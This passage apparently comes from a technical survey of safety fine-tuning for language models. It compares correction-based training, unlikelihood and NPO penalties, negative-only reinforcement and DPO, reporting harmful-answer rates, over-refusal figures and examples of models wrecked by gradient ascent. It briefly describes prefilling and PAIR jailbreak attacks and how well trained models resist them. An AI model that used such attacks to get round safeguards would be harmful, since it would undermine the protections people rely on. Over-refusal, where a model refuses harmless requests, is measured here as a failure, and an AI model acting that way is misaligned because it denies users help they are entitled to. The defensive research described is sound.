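| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The safety average combines the harmful-answer rates on three tests with the refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest. ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO, reasoned almost as well and took about one-seventh the time, including the time to write the corrections. It was faster mainly because the model wrote each answer only once, before training began.

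This is good evidence that training on corrections can take less compute than training with rewards, but it comes from one very small model. GRPO also used ThinkSafe's optimizer and batch size, which may not have suited it. The same classifier filtered ThinkSafe's data, provided GRPO's rewards and graded the harmful-request tests. Korbak and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness. Filtering the data with a different classifier made little difference to ThinkSafe's results.

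ThinkSafe worked much better on larger models. It lowered the safety average of Qwen3-8B from 19.6% to 4.5% (lower is safer) and slightly improved its reasoning. The form of the correction also mattered. DirectRefusal, which trains on ready-made refusals preceded by a fixed line of reasoning, made Qwen3-0.6B refuse 83.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 6.4% for ThinkSafe. The two methods used different data, so the ready-made refusals may not explain the whole gap. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, the safety average of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, although Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer.

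### Correcting each token of the model's own answer

ThinkSafe trains on a fixed set of answers, and the model may never write those sentences when people use it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes OPSA, a method that corrects whatever the current model writes.

The model first answers a request x without any instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same request and the same answer, preceded by an instruction c. At every position, the copy computes its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the model's probabilities toward them. If y is the model's answer, P the current model and P₀ the frozen copy, the loss is

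Σₜ KL( P₀(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The copy's instruction, c, is to refuse when the request is harmful and to help without disclaimers when it is harmless. In the main experiments, the loss gave equal weight to this divergence and to the same divergence with the two models swapped.

Suppose that, for the first token of its answer to a harmful request, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "I", as in "I can't", a probability of 0.2. The instructed copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss above gives the score of "I" an upward push of 0.7 and the score of "Sure" an equal downward push. The mistake loses probability, as it would under a penalty, but the copy also determines which token gains it. Where the two models give similar probabilities, there is almost no push.

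To find where the disagreements occur, Fu and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful requests and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the instructed copy. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens of the answer and had faded by about the 30th. It was especially large at words that signal compliance, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that begin a structured document. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of a corrected answer equally, so the few tokens that decide between refusing and complying make up only a small part of the loss.

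The researchers compared OPSA with their own version of ThinkSafe on five reasoning models, using the same requests. On average, OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe on a combined safety measure and 3.04 points higher on reasoning. The safety gain was 8.85 points on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.30 on Qwen3-8B, where ThinkSafe already scored 96.08 out of 100. OPSA usually reduced over-refusal too. The one clear exception was Qwen3-1.7B, where the refusal rate on one set of harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 20.8%.

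These gains may not come from training on the model's own answers. OPSA's copy also gets an instruction to help with harmless requests, which ThinkSafe doesn't use, and this could explain some of the drop in over-refusal. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, on-policy self-distillation was only slightly safer than ThinkSafe and less safe than ThinkSafe + KL, and it used more than ten times as much compute.

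The choice of instruction makes a large difference. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which it turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained models with three of these instructions. The model trained with an instruction that flipped 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers still answered 73.0% of the harmful requests in a common test, while the model trained with one that flipped 77.5% answered 5.1%.

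The stronger instruction allows only a brief refusal and forbids the model to offer a safer version of what the user asked for. On the car-thief question, it would teach the blunt refusal that Constitutional AI was meant to avoid. Fu and colleagues' detailed results show over-refusal increasing with flip rates, although they write that there was no corresponding increase. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of one set of harmless requests after training with the weak instruction and 23.5% after training with the strong one. Developers who want a model to give partial help must include that help in the corrections or reward it, as Yuan and colleagues do in safe-completion training.

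### Recovering from a mistaken opening

OPSA's corrections are concentrated in the first tokens, which suggests that it should help most against prefilling attacks. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Against the DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, they succeeded 53.2% of the time before safety training, 14.3% after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. None succeeded against two of the Qwen models trained with OPSA.

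One likely reason is that OPSA trains on answers that have already started badly. The instructed copy takes the model's own harmful opening and computes what should come next, so the model can learn to return to a safe answer. ThinkSafe's corrected answers are safe from the first word, so they contain no such examples. OPSA was less reliable against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works, and did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

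Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, teach recovery more directly, in mathematics. Their method samples eight solutions to each problem and keeps the ones that end in a wrong answer. It cuts each of these off halfway, has the model write five new continuations, and saves those that reach the right answer. The model then trains on the saved continuations with the loss

−Σⱼ log P(zⱼ | problem, mistaken opening, z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁)

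where z is the continuation. The mistaken opening is only context, like the toxic text in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the model learns what to write after the mistake without learning to make it.

On AIME 2025, a test based on a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% before this training and 37.5% after it. Training on the same number of fully correct solutions gave 34.7%. Adding more correct solutions raised accuracy to at most 35.3%, with 8,000 examples, and it fell back to 30.0% with 10,000. The method never checks whether the first half of a failed solution contains the error, so some of the "mistaken" openings may have been sound.

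For harmful requests, the equivalent would be an answer that begins to give theft instructions, stops, and gives the overview instead. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but the results on prefilling attacks make it plausible that training on such answers would help.

### Learning from feedback on a failed attempt

A general instruction to refuse is the same for every harmful request. Feedback can be more specific. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use comments on a particular failed attempt, such as an error message from a program. In their method, SDPO, the model answers a question x, receives feedback f, and then matches a copy of itself that has read the feedback:

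Σₜ KL( P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Training treats the probabilities on the right as fixed, so the model moves toward the informed copy rather than the other way around.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model uses `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The copy of the model rereads the old solution instead of writing a new one. It gives a much lower probability to the few tokens where the mistake is and about the same probability as before to the rest.

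A reward alone carries much less information, because it gives the whole answer a single number. GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group get the same reward, which often happens when a task is too hard and every attempt fails. The same could happen with a model that complies with a harmful request every time. SDPO can still train the model on such attempts because it uses feedback on what was wrong with each one.

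SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. These problems have clear right answers and precise error messages. A critique like the one in the wifi example could serve as the feedback for a harmful request, but Hübotter and colleagues tested only coding, science and the use of software tools.

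### Whether the corrector knows better

All these methods rely on the corrector having knowledge the learner lacks. When the corrector is the same model given extra text, that text has to supply the knowledge or bring out knowledge the model already has.

ThinkSafe and OPSA rely on an instruction to draw safe answers from the model. Lee and colleagues warn that a model without earlier safety training may not write usable refusals even when told to. After ThinkSafe, their weakest model, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered 74% of the harmful requests in one test, down from 82%. An outside teacher can do better in such cases. On a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, a method that used a larger model's reasoning reached a safety average of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for ThinkSafe (lower is better), but it lost about three points in reasoning.

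The instructed copy also gets help that the model won't have in use, because someone has already labeled each request as harmful or harmless and the copy only has to act on the label. The model therefore learns the boundary set by those labels. If the car-thief question is labeled harmful, the model learns to refuse it, even if the copy could have handled it well.

Feedback doesn't always show a model how to correct a mistake. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as agents that handle customer service requests or carry out tasks in simulated apps. The feedback, such as a tool's output, showed what happened after an action but not what the agent should have done. SDPO brought only modest gains, and GRPO, which had access to rewards, did better on both tasks. The researchers got better results than either method when they also trained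 the model to predict the feedback. With Qwen3-8B, this approach scored 6.4 percentage points higher than SDPO and 4.1 higher than GRPO on customer service.

### When matching a better copy makes a model worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a model can get worse while moving toward a corrector, here a copy of the model, that earns higher rewards. The problem is the direction of the divergence. SDPO puts the model first and the copy second, so its divergence is most sensitive to answers that the model gives often and the copy almost never gives.

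Their proof uses three possible answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The figures below are invented but follow the same pattern.

| Answer | Reward | Model | Informed copy | Model after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe overview | 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Blunt refusal | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Theft instructions | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Average reward | | 0.350 | 0.695 | 0.345 |

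The copy is much better than the model and gives theft instructions less often. But the two differ most on blunt refusals, so the step mainly takes probability from those. That probability goes to both of the other answers, with more going to the theft instructions because they were more common to begin with, and the average reward falls.

In this simple case, the setback is temporary, since the model would match the copy if training continued. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a model can settle permanently on a worse policy, because methods such as SDPO correct each token separately. An early token affects which situations the model reaches later, but the update for that token doesn't account for later disagreement. In a constructed problem with two decisions, token-by-token updates settle on an average reward of 1/3, while updates that account for later disagreement reach 2/5.

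Their remedy puts the copy first in the divergence, which moves each answer's probability toward the copy's in proportion to the gap between them. In the table, the probability of the theft instructions would immediately start falling from 0.40 toward 0.30. The remedy also gives early tokens credit or blame for later disagreement. It generally outperformed SDPO in four science subjects, and SDPO's results in biology declined after about 100 training steps.

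The proofs show that these failures are possible but don't establish that they are common in safety training. The closest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-0.6B with each direction of the divergence and with the mix. All three versions had nearly the same overall safety score. Putting the copy first gave the fewest harmful answers (11.8%, compared with 15.4% for the mix) but the most over-refusal (10.3%, compared with 6.4% for the mix). Delayed disagreement may also be less of a problem for refusals, where most of the disagreement comes in the first few tokens, than for long tasks in which an early choice causes harm much later.

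### What failed corrections add

Most of these methods keep the good corrections and discard the rest. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the failed corrections are useful too. The model makes a first attempt, receives a critique and writes a revision, much as in Constitutional AI. The revision then becomes a training target for the original question, without the critique. This last step matters because ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange improved the revisions but did little for first attempts.

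The simplest version trains only on correct revisions. The researchers' preferred version weights each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25, so training makes the incorrect revision less likely. Comparing revisions with first attempts also preserves the training signal when nearly every revision is correct, whereas comparing revisions with each other would give weights close to zero.

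Training only on correct revisions did worse than the methods that also used failed ones. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, so it is unclear whether this holds for harmful requests, where a failed revision might be evasive or still contain some of the harmful instructions.

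## Penalizing mistakes directly

Penalizing a mistake is usually easier than correcting it, because a judge only has to recognize the bad answer, while a correction requires a person or model to write a good one. Someone who couldn't write a careful reply to the question about car thieves can still see that step-by-step theft instructions are the wrong reply.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) argue in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that penalizing bad answers costs less than training on good ones. Users report bad answers and testers provoke them, and developers can automate much of this work, whereas good answers often require paid writers. One harmful answer can also lose a user's trust, however many good ones came before it, so Yao and colleagues think a developer with little money should stop the harm first. Paying for good answers may not be enough either. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples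 for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) reports that good safe examples are hard to construct because the requirements are ambiguous and varied. It also finds that the two answers in a preference pair often differ only marginally in harmlessness, so raising the probability of the better one may teach some of the harm too.

A penalty doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Defenders of penalties reply that a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about how people answer questions, so when the bad answer becomes less likely, a better one it has already learned can take its place. How well this works depends on what other answers the model has learned.

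### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a penalty that became a standard point of comparison. If p is the probability the model gives to an unwanted token at some position, the loss for that token is

−log(1 − p)

The loss is 2.30 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.01 when p is 0.01, and zero when the model never produces the token. The developer adds up this loss over the unwanted tokens, multiplies the total by a weight α, and adds the ordinary loss for the tokens the model should write.

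The gradient shows what the penalty does to the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The unwanted token's score gets a downward push of p. Every other token v, with probability p_v, gets an upward push of

p_v × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 0.8 and two alternatives have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. The penalty gives the unwanted token a downward push of 0.8 and the alternatives upward pushes of 0.6 and 0.2. The alternative that was three times as likely gets three times the push, so what replaces the mistake depends on the probabilities the model already assigns. As the unwanted token's probability approaches zero, all the pushes fade.

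In the combined loss, ordinary training works against part of this, because it lowers the score of every token except the one in the example. With α set to 1, the two effects on the other tokens cancel when p is 0.5. When p is higher, the penalty's effect is larger and their scores rise.

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always picked the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalized tokens that had already appeared in the text, except when one was the correct next token. In a second, on-policy version, the model wrote its own continuations and the loss penalized the phrases it repeated. Fewer than 1,500 of these updates reduced the repetition substantially.

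### Penalizing contradictions

A program can easily detect repetition. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applies the same loss to a fault that depends on meaning, a chatbot contradicting something it has already said. The researchers used pairs of sentences that people had helped to label as consistent, unrelated or contradictory. They trained the model normally on the consistent and unrelated pairs, and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of about 110,000 contradictions.

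They measured the results with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token. A lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence that follows from the first | 8.54 | 9.1 |
| Neutral sentence | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradiction | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 |

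Before the training, the model usually assigned higher probability to contradictions than to neutral sentences, probably because a contradiction repeats most of the words of the sentence it contradicts. The neutral sentence received the higher probability in only 18% of pairs before the training and in 78% afterward. With whole conversations as context, the figure rose from 36.8% to 69.8%.

The model also learned to use context. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker didn't like running, and fell from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker did. This matters for behavioral boundaries because whether an answer is acceptable often depends on the request.

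Li and colleagues changed two things at once: they added the penalty, and they trained the model on consistent sentences from this dataset, which the baseline model had not seen. The fall from 26.2 to 3.1 seems to come more from those good examples than from the penalty. The experiment also measured the probability the model assigned to sentences the researchers supplied, which is only indirect evidence of what it would write.

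### Why an unlimited penalty wrecks a model

A simpler way to penalize a bad answer is to run ordinary training in reverse. SFT minimizes −log P(y | x), so minimizing log P(y | x) should undo it. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the loss that training normally reduces.

The logarithm of the bad answer's probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss by making that answer even less likely. The downward push on each unwanted token is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.9 the push is 0.1, and at 0.01 it is 0.99. This continued push eventually damages the model's other answers, which depend on the same parameters.

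Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and saw both benefit and damage. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. By about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful requests with only blank space. In another run of that length, the model also lost the ability to answer ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed the heading "Answer:" over and over.

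Yao and colleagues therefore added training on ordinary questions to protect the model's other abilities, along with a loss that trains it to give unrelated responses to harmful requests. They report better alignment than reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2% of the computing time. But because they had only bad examples, they deliberately set a low standard for success and counted nonsense as a good response to a harmful request. In the car-thief example, this would move the theft instructions' 0.50 to the row for nonsense, which wouldn't help anyone who asked the question for a good reason.

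An earlier experiment kept the plain penalty under control. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), He and Glass listed 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid", and used a search program to find inputs that made a small chatbot likely to give them. Training lowered the probability of each reply only while the search could still find an input likely to produce it. Each penalty step was paired with a step of ordinary training.

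On a dataset of technical support chats, training cut the search's success rate for malicious replies in the training list from 16.4% to zero. For a separate list of 500 similar replies that the model had not trained on, the rate fell from 12.6% to 2%, and to zero when He and Glass also penalized 2,000 paraphrases of replies in the training list. The model's perplexity on normal text rose only from 59.5 to 60.4 without the paraphrases and to 62.1 with them.

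This is early evidence that a penalty can generalize, although the new replies were close variants of the old ones ("you are so stupid"). Penalizing whole sentences can also suppress harmless words. "You" and "are" appear in many insults, and they became less likely in harmless text too. The researchers fixed this by exempting seven very common tokens.

### Negative preference optimization

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds the stopping rule into the loss. The method, NPO, starts from DPO and drops the better answer from each preference pair, so that only the bad one remains. If P is the current model and P₀ is a frozen copy from before this training, the loss for a bad answer y to a request x is

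(2/β) log(1 + (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β)

β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss approaches zero as the bad answer's probability approaches zero, so it can't fall without limit.

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log P multiplied by a weight:

W = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

At the start of training, P equals P₀ and the weight is 1, so NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the bad answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The table shows the resulting push for an invented single-token answer that starts with a probability of 0.9.

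| Unwanted token's probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Unlikelihood training and NPO both stop penalizing a token once it has become rare, but they use different measures of rarity. Unlikelihood training uses each token's own probability, while NPO compares the whole answer's probability with its value at the start of training and applies the same weight to every token in the answer.

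A smaller β makes the penalty last longer. With β set to 0.1, the weight doesn't fall to 0.02 until the answer is 10²⁰ times less likely than it was. In a 200-token answer, that takes only a 21% drop in each token's probability. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier. The distance between the trained model and the original grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO, so NPO slows the drift but does not stop it.

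The main experiments used TOFU, a test in which a model has learned facts about 200 invented authors and must forget some of them, so that it behaves as if it had never trained on those authors. With gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's usefulness. With retuned weights, this combination worked even for forgetting 90% of them.

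The ordinary training protected the other facts, and giving it more weight also improved the forgetting, up to a point. The researchers suggest that this training preserves the structure of an answer while the penalty removes the facts. When asked about a forgotten author, the trained model writes a fluent sentence in the usual form but with the wrong details. That counts as success in TOFU, but it would be a strange way to handle a dangerous request, since fluent but wrong instructions for handling chemicals could hurt someone.

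Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether penalties alone steer a model in a consistent direction. At saved points during training, they calculated whether the next penalty step would make the fully trained model's answers more likely. With NPO on TOFU, it did so at every point they measured. This is partly expected, because only the penalties were changing the model, but it shows that the model didn't keep changing direction before reaching its final answers.

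### Learning mathematics from wrong answers alone

The most striking result in favor of penalties comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program checked the final answers. Correct solutions got a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1.

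The researchers then split this training in two. They trained one version of each model only to make its correct solutions more likely, and another only to make its wrong solutions less likely. They tested both versions on new MATH problems and on problems from two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23, measuring how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of up to 256 attempts was.

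| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On MATH, penalties alone improved single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did. With 256 attempts, the penalized model did as well as the original, while the model trained on its correct solutions did worse. Rewarding correct solutions concentrates the model's probability on the few approaches it sampled, so it stops producing others. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

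The gradient helps explain why the penalties did so little damage. In the simplified loss that Zhu and colleagues analyze, the downward push on a token in a wrong solution is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Most tokens in a wrong solution are good ones, such as ordinary grammar and correct intermediate steps, yet they all get the same reward of −1. But the model gives many of these tokens a probability near 1, and at 0.99 the push is only about 0.01. The push is strongest, at 0.25, when the probability is 0.5. The alternatives to the penalized token gain in proportion to their current probabilities, as in unlikelihood training.

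The result depends heavily on what the model already knows. In Qwen3-4B, penalties brought out an ability that the model already had. This model can reason at length before answering, and in that mode it solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems in one attempt. The researchers trained it with this mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its score to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while rewarding only correct solutions didn't improve it.

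After hundreds of steps, however, training on wrong solutions alone made the model worse. Adding back the rewards for correct solutions at one-tenth strength fixed this and gave the best overall results, 76.6% on MATH in one attempt and 96.7% in 256 attempts. He and Glass had also found that ordinary training with a weight as low as 0.1 was enough to keep their chatbot from deteriorating.

Penalties had a different effect in ordinary reinforcement learning. When Wang, Wang and colleagues applied their test to GRPO and to an older method, PPO, the negative part of the loss mostly offset the positive part and didn't consistently steer the model toward its final answers. They suggest that the negative part keeps the model exploring.

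### Whether prohibitions are easier to specify

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, offers a general theory of why penalties work. The theory is based on a difference between two questions that a developer can ask the people who grade answers.

According to Cheng, which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why, and on many qualities at once, such as accuracy, tone and length. The right amount of each quality depends on the others, so no finite set of comparisons can fully specify what people want. A model trained on such comparisons learns superficial signs of quality instead. One of these is agreement with the user, which graders tend to like. This would explain why models trained on human preferences often flatter people.

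The second question is what is wrong with an answer. Cheng thinks each possible fault can be checked separately. An answer either contains malware or doesn't, whatever its tone. Each new prohibition removes some answers without readmitting any that earlier ones removed. Cheng argues that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer is acceptable. The argument draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it.

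Prohibitions can only shrink the set of allowed answers, which doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are good. A model that refuses every request or prints only blank space breaks none of the prohibitions Cheng lists. To rule these out, a developer would have to prohibit unhelpful answers, and deciding when a refusal is unhelpful requires the same kind of judgment about context that the theory assigns to preferences. Cheng partly concedes this, saying that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions, and proposes prohibitions only for safety, accuracy and consistency.

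Even in safety, the line is often less clear than in the malware example. Al Hasan and Biswas's two graders, for example, disagreed substantially about which answers were harmful. The same technical details can be acceptable for one purpose and dangerous for another. Cheng's description fits a small set of flagrant violations, similar to Anthropic's hard constraints, better than it fits the car-thief question.

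Cheng's evidence also supports penalties less than it appears to. Constitutional AI, one of the main examples, has principles that mostly describe what to avoid, but it corrects mistakes first and penalizes them only later, in reinforcement learning. So a developer can accept that prohibitions are easier to write down than preferences and still teach those prohibitions through corrected mistakes.

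### From mathematics to harmful requests

The mathematics result depends on two conditions that may not hold for harmful requests. A program could check every answer, and the model could usually find the right one already. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.9% of the MATH problems when given 256 attempts at each.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the second condition by repeating the split between right and wrong answers on tasks that varied in difficulty for the model. They used MATH500, a set of math problems, and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that their models could almost never solve. Each model trained for 300 steps on problems of the same general kind.

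| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7% | 1.5% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Right answers only | 70.3% | 24.8% | 35.7% | 13.0% |
| Both | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |

On the logic puzzles, the models learned nothing from penalties alone. Almost every answer was wrong, so lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly raised the probability of others. Rewarding the few right answers worked much better, and combining rewards and penalties worked best. Penalties therefore help even on unfamiliar tasks, but only when the model also learns from some right answers.

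Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone work only on tasks where the model is already proficient. They class mathematics as a weak area for Llama, but penalties alone produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points it gained from full training. This suggests that it may be enough for the model to produce right answers fairly often, as Llama did on a third of the problems.

By this standard, harmful requests could fall on either side. A model that has already had some safety training refuses many of them, so it already produces good answers. The helpful-only model at the start of Constitutional AI almost always complied, which puts it closer to the logic puzzles. The same may be true of a well-trained model facing a jailbreak that nearly always works, which is where a developer most needs the training to succeed. Penalties are still more promising here than on the puzzles, because a refusal is short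 and takes no special skill, so a model is much more likely to produce one by chance than to solve a hard puzzle.

The first condition, checkable answers, is harder to meet. In mathematics, an answer that isn't wrong is right, so any probability taken from the wrong answers must go to the right one. For the car-thief question, the harmless answers include the overview, the blunt refusal and the nonsense. If the theft instructions' probability were divided among the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, the blunt refusal would still be twice as likely as the overview. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" that can make the split even more uneven by moving probability toward the answer that is already most likely. A judge that only detects harm would accept all of these results.

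One solution is to train with rewards that a program can verify, as is done for mathematics. *AlphaAlign* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, and defines the goal as refusing every harmful request and complying with every harmless one. Refusing a harmless request therefore counts as a mistake, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything. But as with ThinkSafe and OPSA, someone has to label each request as harmful or harmless in advance, and neither label fits a request that deserves partial help, such as the car-thief question.

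A mathematics model succeeds if any of its 256 attempts is right, so the variety that penalties preserve is an advantage. In safety, repeated attempts help an attacker, who needs only one harmful answer. If 1% of a model's answers to a harmful request are harmful, the chance of at least one in 256 attempts is about 92%.

Penalizing a model's own answers has trouble eliminating rare mistakes. With eight sampled answers per request, a harmful answer with a 1% probability appears in only about 8% of the groups, and when it doesn't appear, there is nothing to penalize. Zhu and colleagues count this as a strength because training stops by itself once the model has mastered a problem, but for harmful requests it can stop too early. Developers can get around this by penalizing a fixed collection of bad answers or by searching for inputs that still produce them, as He and Glass did. Training on corrected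 answers doesn't have this problem, since it keeps making the good answer more likely even when the model no longer samples the bad one.

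## Training on pairs of bad and good answers

A corrected answer usually differs from the mistake in many ways. The overview of car theft may be safer, shorter and friendlier than the theft instructions, and SFT makes all three qualities more likely. Similarly, penalizing the instructions makes both their dangerous details and their clear grammar less likely. Training on both answers together is meant to cancel out what they have in common, leaving mostly the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

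In DPO, this cancellation is exact for any tokens the two answers share at the start. The loss depends on the ratio between the answers' probabilities, and a shared opening multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the loss doesn't push those tokens in either direction. After the first token that differs, the cancellation is only partial, because the later tokens follow different text.

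A model can learn something from the difference between two answers even when neither is very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes DPO training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, on pairs of answers from weak models. When the preferred answers came from a model with only 3 billion parameters, Tülu scored 0.4 points higher on average than when it was trained on its standard preference data, whose preferred answers were much better. Training on preferred answers from a small Llama model raised Tülu's accuracy on grade-school math problems by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was worse at these problems than Tülu. These tests measured general ability, not safety.

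### How DPO turns comparisons into a loss

Anthropic trained its early assistants on human choices in two stages, first training a preference model and then applying reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss can replace both stages.

1. Assume that each answer y to a request x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so equal rewards give 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences.
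2. Reinforcement learning looks for the model P with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model P₀. A larger β keeps P closer to P₀.
3. The exact solution to that problem is P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
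4. Put this reward into the formula from the first step. Both answers respond to the same request, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels.

The developer then trains P to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) )

A training step raises log P(y⁺ | x) and lowers log P(y⁻ | x), and it gives both changes the same weight, β times

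w = σ( β log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) − β log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) )

At the start, P equals P₀ and w is 0.5. During training, w rises toward 1 if the worse answer becomes more likely relative to the better one, and falls toward 0 if it becomes less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's text to degenerate.

Suppose that training on the car-thief question has raised the probability of the overview from 0.15 to 0.45 and cut that of the theft instructions from 0.50 to 0.05. With β = 1, w is 0.03 and training on this pair has nearly stopped. With β = 0.1, a common setting, w is still 0.42. The loss depends only on the gap, so it also allows likelihood displacement.

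### Turning a revision into a pair

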